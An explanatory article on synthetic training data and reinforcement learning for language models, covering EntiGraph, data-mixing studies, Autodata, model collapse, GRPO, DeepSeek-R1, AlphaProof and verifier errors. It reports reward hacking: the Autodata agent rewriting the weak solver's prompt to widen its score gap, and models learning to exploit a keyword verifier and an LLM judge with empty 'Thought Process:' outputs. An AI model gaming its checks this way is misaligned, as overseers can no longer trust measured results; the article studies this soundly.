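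In their method, EntiGraph, a model first lists the people, places and ideas in a document. It then takes two or three of these at a time and writes about how they relate, with the document in its prompt. GPT-4 produced 455 million tokens this way from 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, on this text and tested it with 4,609 four-option questions about the originals, which it couldn't consult. Its accuracy rose from 39.49% to 56.22%. Training on the originals alone slightly lowered its accuracy. Training on plain rewrites of the originals helped, but adding more rewrites soon made little difference, probably because they were too similar.

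The untrained Llama scored 60.35% when a search tool supplied relevant passages, so training on the synthetic text gave about 80% of the benefit of using the search tool. GPT-4 scored 51.30% without the documents. Once trained, the smaller model therefore outscored the family of models that wrote its training data, which suggests that much of what it learned came from the 265 documents and not from GPT-4's own knowledge.

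Yang and colleagues say that EntiGraph rearranges knowledge without creating any, and model this as a network of facts. Suppose the documents link A to B, B to C, and D to E. Memorising them gives a model three of the 20 possible ordered links between the five items. If the generator picks the pair A and C, it can follow the path through B and write down the link from A to C, but it can add nothing for A and D because no path connects them.

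The chance of picking A and C in each draw is 1 in 20, so the chance that the link has been added after t draws is 1 − (19/20)ᵗ. This is 64% after 20 draws and over 99% after 100. But the total never rises above four links out of 20, however much compute the developer uses. The full model, with many such links at different distances, closely fits how accuracy rose with the amount of synthetic text. It also predicts that accuracy will level off once the generator has written out everything that follows from the documents.

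### How much synthetic text to mix in

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the largest controlled comparison, reported in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, mixing web text with rewritten pages or generated textbooks. They judged each model by its loss on unseen human text, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token.

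When the training budget was large, a mix of one third rewritten pages and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as web text alone. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training only on web text. Textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text. For a billion-parameter model, a mix with one third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, while a mix with two thirds textbooks stayed behind. In a finer search, the best share of Wikipedia-style rewrites was about 30%.

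A bigger generator didn't necessarily help. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were more useful than those by a 3-billion-parameter one, but the 70-billion-parameter version's Wikipedia-style rewrites were consistently worse than the 8-billion-parameter model's. This makes sense if rewriting is mainly restating facts, which takes much less knowledge than writing a textbook.

The effect of model size on the best mix is less clear. Kang and colleagues found that larger models tolerated a high synthetic share less well. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports the opposite trend in training runs of about a trillion tokens. The best synthetic share rose from 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 25% for one with 6 billion. But 25% was the largest share tested at the bigger size, and the two studies used different methods to generate synthetic data. In both studies,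 a mixture worked better than either source alone.

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) asked how much rewriting a fixed supply of human text could improve a model when compute is unlimited. They trained models with 300 million parameters on 164,000 web documents, or 200 million tokens. The best model trained without synthetic text had a loss of 3.55. Adding 32 rewrites of every document lowered the loss to 3.41, which they estimate would otherwise have required 1.48 times as much human text. By that point, additional rewrites were barely lowering the loss.

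The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, so 32 for each document come to about 3.7 billion tokens. They replaced about 96 million tokens of human text, so each human token replaced took roughly 39 synthetic ones. A better method split each document into pieces and inserted generated reasoning that connected each piece to the next. This worked as well as having 1.80 times as much human text, and took about 14 synthetic tokens for each human token replaced.

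The generator in this experiment was Llama 3.1 8B, from a family of models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the new models could have gained from far more than 200 million tokens of human text. Kim and colleagues argue that distillation doesn't explain all the improvement, partly because synthetic data helped more capable student models more. They didn't train a generator from scratch on the 200 million tokens, because a model trained on so little text wouldn't have been good enough to follow instructions.

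### Autodata: revising a question until it is useful

In the methods described so far, a person decides in advance what the generator should write. In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta (2026) let an AI agent test and revise its own examples. The agent's task was to write questions that a strong model could answer and a weak one couldn't, and the team then trained the weak model on those questions.

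The main experiment started from over 10,000 computer science papers. Kimi-K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, acted as the agent. For each paper, it wrote background, a question, a reference answer and a rubric (a list of weighted criteria for marking answers). After a check for problems such as background that gave away the answer, two models from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family tried the question: a strong solver with 397 billion parameters and a weak solver with 4 billion. Each could make three attempts, which Kimi marked against the rubric on a scale of 0 to 1.

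The agent accepted a question only if the strong solver averaged at least 0.65, the weak solver averaged below 0.5, and the gap was at least 0.2. Otherwise the agent received feedback on what had gone wrong and wrote a new question from a different angle. Accepted questions took 6.59 rounds on average. In 80% of the failed rounds the question was too easy for the weak solver, and in 13% the strong solver couldn't answer it reliably.

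First attempts at a question tended to ask for a general summary of the paper. Later ones asked about particular steps in an algorithm or the reasons for a design choice. In ordinary generation, Kimi reasoned about a question before writing it but didn't test it on the solvers, and the two solvers scored almost the same, 0.677 and 0.696. On the accepted questions, the weak solver averaged 0.458 and the strong one 0.772.

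The agent found acceptable questions for about 2,800 papers, and a final quality check left about 1,300. The team used RL to train the 4-billion-parameter model on these questions, with Kimi marking its answers, and trained another copy on the same number of ordinary questions. They tested both on 100 held-out questions of each kind:

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Ordinary questions (easier) | Agent's questions (harder) |
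|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| Ordinary generated questions | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| Agent's revised questions | 0.774 | 0.632 |

The harder test favours the second copy because the test questions came from the same process as that copy's training data. Kimi also wrote both sets of questions and marked the answers. But the copy trained on revised questions also did better on the ordinary questions, where the other copy had the advantage.

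In an experiment on legal reasoning, the ordinary questions were too hard for the small model, which often scored zero on every attempt. RL learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones, so it gains almost nothing from a question on which every attempt fails. This time the agent made the questions easier. On PRBench-Legal, an outside test marked by GPT-5, the small model's score rose from 0.280 to 0.377 after training on the ordinary questions and to 0.441 after training on the revised ones. The 397-billion-parameter model scored 0.404 without extra training.

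The gains in scientific reasoning were much smaller. On an outside benchmark, accuracy rose from 50.43% to 51.10% with ordinary questions and to 51.47% with revised ones. On one set of held-out questions, more than half of the newly correct answers came from the model finishing its reasoning before it ran out of tokens.

The computer science and legal experiments compare equal numbers of questions but not equal compute, because the agent ran several rounds of writing and testing for each question it kept. Kulikov and colleagues describe this as converting compute into better training data. The extra compute might instead have produced a larger set of ordinary questions. The science experiment gives some reason to doubt that this would have worked as well, since adding 9,000 ordinary questions to 9,000 revised ones gave slightly worse average results than the revised questions alone.

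Most of the facts behind the questions came from papers, court opinions and other documents that people wrote. The method also depended on two models far larger than the one it trained. Kimi restated the papers as questions and rubrics, and the solvers' scores served as a filter. The team later had an AI system improve the agent's instructions, which raised the share of questions meeting a similar standard from 62.1% to 79.6%. One of the new instructions was to reject any question that a solver could answer without reading the paper.

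The agent sometimes cheated, for example by changing the weak solver's prompt to tell it to be weak, which widened the gap without improving the question. The team reduced the cheating by restricting what the agent could do. Some accepted questions also depended too much on specific numbers from a paper instead of testing reasoning that would apply elsewhere.

### How a model can forget rare things

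Model collapse is the gradual loss of quality or variety when models train on the output of earlier models. Suppose a dataset contains 100 swan reports, 99 of white swans and one of a black swan. A model learns these proportions perfectly and writes 100 new reports, which become the only training data for the next model.

On average, one of the new reports will mention a black swan, but the chance that none does is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the second model learns that all swans are white, and no later model can recover the black ones. If two reports mention a black swan, the share that the second model learns rises to 2%, and the chance of losing black swans in the next round falls to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Overall, the chance that black swans have disappeared is about 53% after two rounds and 62% after three. If the process continues, one colour eventually takes over completely,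 with a 99% chance that it's white.

Something that made up half the reports would almost certainly survive the first round, so rare things usually disappear first. Real models add errors of their own, because they can't represent every pattern exactly and training doesn't find the best possible parameters.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues made the problem widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that, and repeated this. When they kept none of the original data, performance worsened, with perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token) rising from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance worsened only slightly.

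The later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned a high probability, and also some that it would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model continued with text about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that human data would become more valuable as generated text spread across the web.

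### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing human data

Developers normally keep their old data when they generate more. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared keeping the old data with replacing it, using language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. Each new model started from random parameters. When new synthetic data replaced the old data, the loss on test text rose with every generation. When the researchers added the new data to all the earlier data, the loss stayed the same or fell.

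In the swan example, keeping the original reports keeps the black swan in the dataset. The first synthetic batch makes up half of the collection when it is added, the next a third, and the next a quarter, so each batch has less influence than the one before. If we measure random error by its variance, or average squared size, these batches add at most 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, in units of a single batch's variance. The total never exceeds 0.65, however many batches follow. If each new batch replaces the earlier data instead, each early generation adds almost a full unit.

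Gerstgrasser and colleagues used a similar sum to prove that the error stays below a fixed limit for linear models, which predict with a weighted sum of their inputs. They also tested whether the larger dataset alone explained the benefit by generating equally large datasets that were entirely synthetic. Language models trained on these still got worse, though more slowly.

Keeping the old data didn't prevent all damage. In an experiment with images of faces, the error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. The original dataset in the language experiment was synthetic, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A fixed source that stayed in the training data protected the models, regardless of who or what had written it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion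 mathematically for networks of models that learn from one another, finding that a model can train on purely synthetic data without collapsing if that data comes from a stable source.

Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as collapse. *Position* (2025) finds eight definitions in the literature, some of which conflict, and argues that the threat has been oversimplified. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), one definition requires error to grow without limit, while another only requires that performance stop improving at the usual rate as data is added. Keeping human data could prevent the first kind of collapse but not the second. This may explain why *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse.

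Kang and colleagues tested only one generation of training on model-written text, and their results were mixed. Models trained on rewritten pages showed no sign of collapse, and mixing those pages with web text helped. Models trained on generated textbooks, either alone or as a large share of their data, showed some of the losses that the theory predicts.

### Filtering and checking

Recent work tries to make synthetic data safer by changing either how models learn from it or which examples they see. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports on a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that changed how models learn. Its training method gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts very confidently, so common patterns don't crowd out rare ones. Models trained this way could train on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they showed signs of collapse.

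Verification takes the second approach. Suppose a model answers 100 arithmetic questions and gets 60 right. Training on all 100 answers would teach it its own mistakes. If we check the answers with a calculator and remove the 40 wrong ones, the remaining data is more accurate than the model that wrote it. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which a verified subset worked much better than unverified synthetic data, and in some cases better than the full human-written dataset.

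Choosing between outputs adds information that the generator didn't have. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* points out that a person who picks one output out of 1,024 can add as many as 10 bits, since 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The information comes from whoever or whatever does the choosing, so a poor filter can make the data worse.

*When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) studies organisations that have little data of their own and keep only the synthetic examples that resemble it. It shows mathematically that this selection steadily reduces variety. For example, a filter based on reports from a place with only white swans would discard every black swan the generator still produced. A calculator that checks sums doesn't need typical sums to compare against, because it can work out an unusual one just as easily. Keeping more human data helps, but *Screening Collapse under Recursive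 Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that stability also depends on how good the first model was and how the amount of training data changes over time.

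## How does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks produce training data?

Developers can also use RL to train a language model on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or programming exercises with tests. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes its own training text, as in Self-Instruct, but a verifier scores it, much as the rules of Go scored AlphaGo Zero's games.

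### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a widely used algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). At each step, the program draws a task and has the current model make a group of rollouts. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the rollouts differ. The verifier scores each one, and the program converts the scores into advantages:

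advantage = (score − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model answers a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. An answer's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Each right answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or about −0.58. The update makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to the advantage. An answer has a larger effect on the update when its result is the rarer one. If seven of the eight answers had been right, each would have had an advantage of about +0.38, and the single wrong one about −2.65.

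If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model therefore learns only from tasks it sometimes but not always solves. When it has a 1% chance of solving a problem, all the answers in a group of 16 are wrong about 85% of the time.

Two other parts of the algorithm keep the model from changing too fast. The first is clipping, which stops a batch of rollouts from pushing a token's probability any further once it has changed by a set proportion. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) set the limits at a 40% rise and a 20% fall. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

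The verifier scores only the result, so training reinforces a right answer's bad steps as much as its good ones. Comparing right answers with wrong ones partly corrects for this. Say the model skips a check in one of its two right answers and in five of its six wrong ones. Each right answer has a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so skipping the check gets a total of 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about −1.2, and training discourages it. A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, discards the wrong answers and trains the model to imitate the right ones, including their bad steps. In a controlled experiment, *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) found that rejection fine-tuning produced many invalid shortcuts, while GRPO kept them rare.

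### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, drew wide attention to this kind of training. It writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy kept rising with more RL and with more time spent on each question. On the 2024 AIME, an American school maths competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI published little about the training tasks or the algorithm.

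DeepSeek published much more about its method in January 2025. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict text. It trained this model with GRPO, without first showing it worked solutions, and called the result R1-Zero. The verifier compared final maths answers with reference answers and ran programs against tests. It also rewarded the model for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek didn't use a neural network to judge answers to the reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during large-scale RL.

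During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. (*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) gives 71.0%, the figure from the first version of DeepSeek's paper, instead of 77.9%.) R1-Zero also scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and did better than about 80% of human participants in Codeforces programming contests.

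R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common in its reasoning. DeepSeek gave it no examples of this behavior during RL, although its pretraining text included many people and some AI models working through problems. After about 8,200 steps, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, and both accuracy and length jumped.

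R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and ran RL again. It then sampled many answers from that model and kept the good ones. These answers and some non-reasoning data came to about 800,000 examples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). DeepSeek fine-tuned on them and ran RL one last time. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, only slightly above R1-Zero, but it was much better at following instructions and holding a conversation.

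DeepSeek also used this kind of text to train smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1* notes that small models did better when they learned from the large model's reasoning than when they went through the same RL. DeepSeek had already generated the rollouts, so the smaller models needed only the learning compute. The same was true of the second laboratory in the earlier example, which downloaded finished games.

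### What compute made and what people supplied

At each of R1-Zero's training steps, the model wrote 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. Over 10,400 steps, that makes about 5.3 million rollouts. DeepSeek says the run went through its questions 1.6 times, so there must have been about 208,000 of them, each with a reference answer or a set of tests.

The pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was a far larger input. It had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek writes that this training let the model produce plausible solutions, from which RL could pick out the good ones. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play, but a language model with random parameters would produce meaningless strings of tokens, so every rollout would fail and the advantages would all be zero.

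DeepSeek found that some of the web pages in the pretraining data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, and says it didn't include them on purpose. R1-Zero may therefore have benefited from OpenAI's models, although it's hard to say how much.

DeepSeek also differed from AlphaGo Zero in using more computation for learning than for generation. AlphaGo Zero used hundreds of times as much for generation as for learning. GRPO runs no search, so generating a token takes about one run of the network. By the rule of thumb used earlier, learning from that token takes as much computation as about three runs, and DeepSeek trained on each rollout once. Generation takes a larger share of chip-hours than of arithmetic, because a model writes one token at a time and leaves much of the chip's capacity idle. Discarding groups in which every answer was right or every answer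 was wrong also raises generation's share. If the developer discards four groups in five, it has to generate five for each one it uses.

### AlphaProof: searching for proofs

DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) is the most similar of these systems to AlphaZero, because it combines RL with tree search. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

A proof in Lean is like a one-player game. The position is a list of statements still to prove, and a move is a command called a tactic. For example, in a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n, a tactic might split the problem into two cases, one where n is even and one where n is odd. Lean either rejects a tactic or returns the new list of statements. The proof is finished when the list is empty. Unlike a move in Go, a tactic can replace one statement with several, and the program has to prove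 all of them.

AlphaProof's network suggests tactics and estimates how promising each position is. Go has at most 362 moves in any position, but the number of possible tactics is unlimited, so the network is a language model that writes out some candidates. The search explores them, much as AlphaZero's does. When it finds a complete proof, Lean confirms it and the network trains on the steps, which improves its suggestions for the next search.

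Mathematicians had written too few problems in Lean for this to work on its own, so DeepMind fine-tuned its Gemini language model to translate about a million ordinary maths problems into Lean, which yielded many millions of formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but a mistranslated problem is often still a statement that is either true or false. AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement, so it could learn from many of the bad translations too.

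At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. The two systems together earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. While working on the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variations of them, an early case of a system making its own tasks.

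Lean's check is about as reliable as a verifier can be, but it applies only to the formal statement, so somebody still has to make sure that statement means what the original problem meant. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an audit that reported 4,833 defects in five benchmarks of formal problems. Some statements were trivially true, and others were impossible to prove.

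### Tasks that become too easy

A fixed set of maths problems doesn't get harder as the model improves, whereas in self-play the opponent improves along with the program, so the games stay close. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 12,000 maths problems, with eight rollouts for each. At first the model got all eight right on almost none of the problems. Within 50 steps it did so on more than half, and later on about three quarters. That left only about 3,000 problems from which the model might still learn, and on some of those every rollout was wrong.

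Their remedy is to join two existing problems into a harder one. In their example, the first problem asks for the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The answer is 7, and in the new problem X stands for this answer. The second problem contains the number 1, which is replaced with Y, defined as 6 less than X. Y still equals 1, so the second problem's answer doesn't change, but the model now has to solve the first problem to find it. A language model joins the problems and checks the result.

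With 12,000 problems there are about 144 million ordered pairs, so the supply of combinations is nearly endless. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem:

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Original 12,000 problems | 23.3% |
| 12,000 joined problems | 27.3% |
| About 199,000 joined problems | 30.5% |
| Original problems, then pairs, then triples | 37.9% |

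The second row uses the same number of problems as the first, so the improvement comes from the type of problem, not the number. Xu and colleagues report an even larger gain for a model with 30 billion parameters, from 25.2% to 46.4%. But with the original problems, that model scored lower than a 14-billion-parameter model, so its ordinary training may have gone badly.

People had supplied all the original problems and answers, so the data contained no new mathematics. The extra compute rearranged that material into a form the model could still learn from, as EntiGraph did with the facts in a small collection of documents.

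### How much verifier error training can tolerate

A verifier can reject a right answer, such as "0.5" when it expects "1/2". It can also accept a wrong one, such as a program that passes all the tests but fails on other inputs. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested the effect of such errors by adding them on purpose. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python exercises, each with three tests, and measured the share of tests the model passed on 90 other exercises. With a correct verifier, the share rose from about 49% to 89%.

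In the main experiment, each error reversed the test results for a whole group of rollouts. When this happened to 20% of groups or fewer, the final score stayed within 1 point of the score with a correct verifier. At 30% it was about 2 points lower, and at 40% and above it dropped substantially. These are averages of a few runs on a small set of exercises, and the uncertainty range at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Plesner and colleagues say they haven't found a general limit.

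GRPO's arithmetic explains much of this tolerance. Reversing the scores of a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage, so each right answer in the earlier example would get −1.73 instead of +1.73. If 30% of groups are reversed, the average is 0.7 × 1.73 − 0.3 × 1.73, or about +0.69. Training still favors right answers, but less strongly. At 50%, the average is zero.

Reversing the results of 10% of individual rollouts did more damage than reversing 30% of groups, lowering the best score from 90.0% with the correct verifier to 86.4%. This may be partly because, when all eight answers in a group are wrong, reversing one result makes a wrong answer look like the only success, with an advantage of +2.65. If the whole group is reversed instead, the scores stay equal and the model learns nothing.

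All these errors were random, so the model couldn't learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can learn to cause a verifier's errors matters more than how often the verifier is wrong. In one experiment they describe, the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's real accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. In another, a language model acting as judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning, and after training, 94% of the outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

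Different types of verifier make different errors. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers but accepted no wrong ones. A language model judging answers to the same problems accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Software tests also tend to accept wrong solutions. For 28.5% of sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems, an attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests.

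These errors matter more now that developers use RL for tasks without a single right answer, where a language model usually marks each answer against a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) compared markers for medical, legal and financial questions. Training with Gemma 4 26B as the marker gave scores that averaged only 1 point below those from the best marker tested. Gemma's marking cost about 99% less than that of the leading models used for the final evaluation. But a much weaker marker left a 1.7-billion-parameter model worse than before training. The final evaluation also relied on language models, so it could have missed mistakes they share with the training markers.

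### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

RL clearly makes models more accurate, but researchers disagree about whether it teaches them to solve new problems or only makes them better at finding solutions they could already produce occasionally. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, those abilities come mostly from the pretraining data rather than from the compute used for RL.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the best-known case for the second view. It used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

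On a hypothetical test with two problems, a model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 2% of the time before RL. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average accuracy on one attempt, pass@1, rises from 6% to 45%. But the original model would almost certainly solve both problems if given 256 attempts at each, so pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

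Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. In a training run of their own, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. By contrast, a model distilled from R1's reasoning did better than its base model at every number of attempts they tried.

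A model could reach a right answer by luck, so the researchers also read the base model's reasoning for some of the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 school maths problems that it rarely solved, at least one of its solutions was sound. The base model also assigned quite high probability to the trained model's solutions, but the researchers checked this on only two problems.

A possible objection is that "already in the base model" can mean very little. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that picking tokens at random would produce any solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Before any training, AlphaGo Zero's random network likewise gave every legal move some probability, so in principle it could have played a superhuman game, but nobody would say that it already knew how. The dispute therefore depends on how many attempts a model can be allowed and still count as having an ability. Yue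 and colleagues chose numbers that a developer could run in practice.

Some researchers replied that the training had been too short or too narrow. *Scaling Up RL* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU-hours on some 136,000 tasks. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in maths and by 54.8 points on logic puzzles. These gains are large, but a higher pass@1 could come from new abilities or from more reliable use of old ones.

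*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from the same line of work, reports that more training stopped helping after about 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per task. Increasing the number to 512 led to further improvement. The paper's explanation is that a right answer can lose probability if it doesn't appear among the rollouts, since raising the probability of some answers lowers that of others. When the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no right answer, compared with only 0.6% of groups of 512. Yue and colleagues had tried going from 8 rollouts to 32, which helped slightly, but the base model still eventually outperformed the trained model.

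Abdulsalam and colleagues provide stronger evidence for new abilities because they controlled all of their model's training data. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". They then used RL to train it to reduce a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. The harder problems needed more steps than would fit in that limit. In 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 such problems and none at the two hardest of five levels. After RL, the model reliably solved those within 16 attempts.

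It had learned to combine steps. For example, it turned "bae" directly into "a" without first writing "bc", although the pretraining examples had contained only single steps. Qwen3-4B learned similar shortcuts for simplifying logic circuits, and could apply them to a type of circuit that had never required them during training. However, RL built these shortcuts from individual steps the pretrained model already knew, and that model might have solved more of the problems with a higher token limit.

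More detailed rewards may also help. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a single AIME problem that it solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10.2%, while also rewarding five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. They argue that RL can therefore teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows, although a 3.9% success rate is not that rare. When they first trained the model to avoid the right answer, reducing its success rate to zero, it never reached the answer with either kind of reward. The intermediate rewards also gave the model a lot of information about the solution, which someone had to know beforehand.

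Other results suggest that much of the gain comes from abilities the model already had. Clay and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can improve at maths even when its rewards are random, and so contain no information about which answers are right, provided it trains on a narrow set of maths problems. The same treatment cut another model's score on school maths problems from 86% to about 32%, so the effect depends on what the model already tends to do. Yin, Fu and colleagues (*Where and What to Reward*, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on ordinary chat requests, using a model of human preferences to score its responses without reference answers. Its score on a maths test rose from 71.6% to 79.2%, nearly matching the 79.8% it reached when trained on maths problems with a verifier.

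Recent studies that follow individual problems find that models gain the ability to solve some problems and lose the ability to solve others in the same RL run, so the total they can solve can fall even though they have learned something new. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), the trained model solved some maths problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but could no longer solve some others. Limiting the updates to the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 on difficult tests above the base model's.

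*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that fits most of these results. The paper reports that a model trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems improves mainly on the easy ones. Hard problems do most to extend the range of problems the model can solve, but too much training on them makes it forget how to solve easier ones. In mathematics, where the base model can already solve many problems, this forgetting can hide the gains. The model has less to forget on unfamiliar tasks such as logic puzzles, so the gains show. This would explain why Yue and colleagues saw the range of solvable problems shrink, while it grew in experiments on less familiar tasks.

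The results may also depend on model size. The largest model Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and most of the replies used much smaller ones. None of these experiments measured pass@k before and after RL on a model as large as DeepSeek-R1.

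## Can a model also invent the tasks it learns from?

In RL on checkable tasks, the model writes its own attempts, but people still supply most of the questions. Some researchers train a model to write the questions too. A proposer sets a task, a solver attempts it several times, and a verifier scores the attempts. Training rewards the solver for right answers and the proposer for useful tasks. The proposer and solver can be separate networks or one network with two prompts. Autodata's agent also adjusted its questions to a model's ability, but a proposer has to keep adjusting as the solver improves.

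### Rewarding the proposer

In Go, an opponent that simply tries to win makes a good training partner, but a proposer that simply tries to defeat the solver can set impossible tasks, such as guessing a number it never reveals. A proposer rewarded when the solver succeeds could ask for 1 + 1 every time. Either way, every attempt would get the same score and the solver would learn nothing.

The usual remedy is to let the solver attempt each task several times and measure the share of attempts that succeed, p. The proposer's reward is then:

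reward = 1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

A task that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns a reward of 0.75, and one that it gets right in seven earns 0.125. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) instead uses p × (1 − p), which is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. The two formulas differ most on tasks that the solver rarely solves. One success in eight earns 0.875 under the first formula, the highest reward possible with eight attempts, but only 0.11 under the second, where the maximum is 0.25.

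Both formulas measure only difficulty, and a task of the right difficulty can still be useless for training. If the task is to predict a coin flip, the solver will be right about half the time but never improve. Most of the work on these systems has gone into finding and fixing problems of this kind.

### Absolute Zero: programs as tasks

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds three kinds of task from short Python programs. For example, a program might double a number and add 1. In the first kind of task, the solver gets the program and the input 5, and has to predict the output, 11. In the second, it gets the program and the output 11, and has to find an input that produces it. In the third, it gets several inputs with their outputs and a short message, and has to write the program. Python then tests the solver's program on input-output pairs the solver hasn't seen.

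A single model plays both roles. As proposer, it writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to get the output. Because Python computes the answer, the answer is right even if the model is wrong about what its own program does. Python also rejects programs that crash, use certain unsafe packages or give different outputs when run twice, which excludes most programs that use randomness. The researchers supplied one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After that, the proposer saw some of its own earlier tasks and had to write something different.

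The table shows the average of each model's scores on programming and maths tests:

| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |
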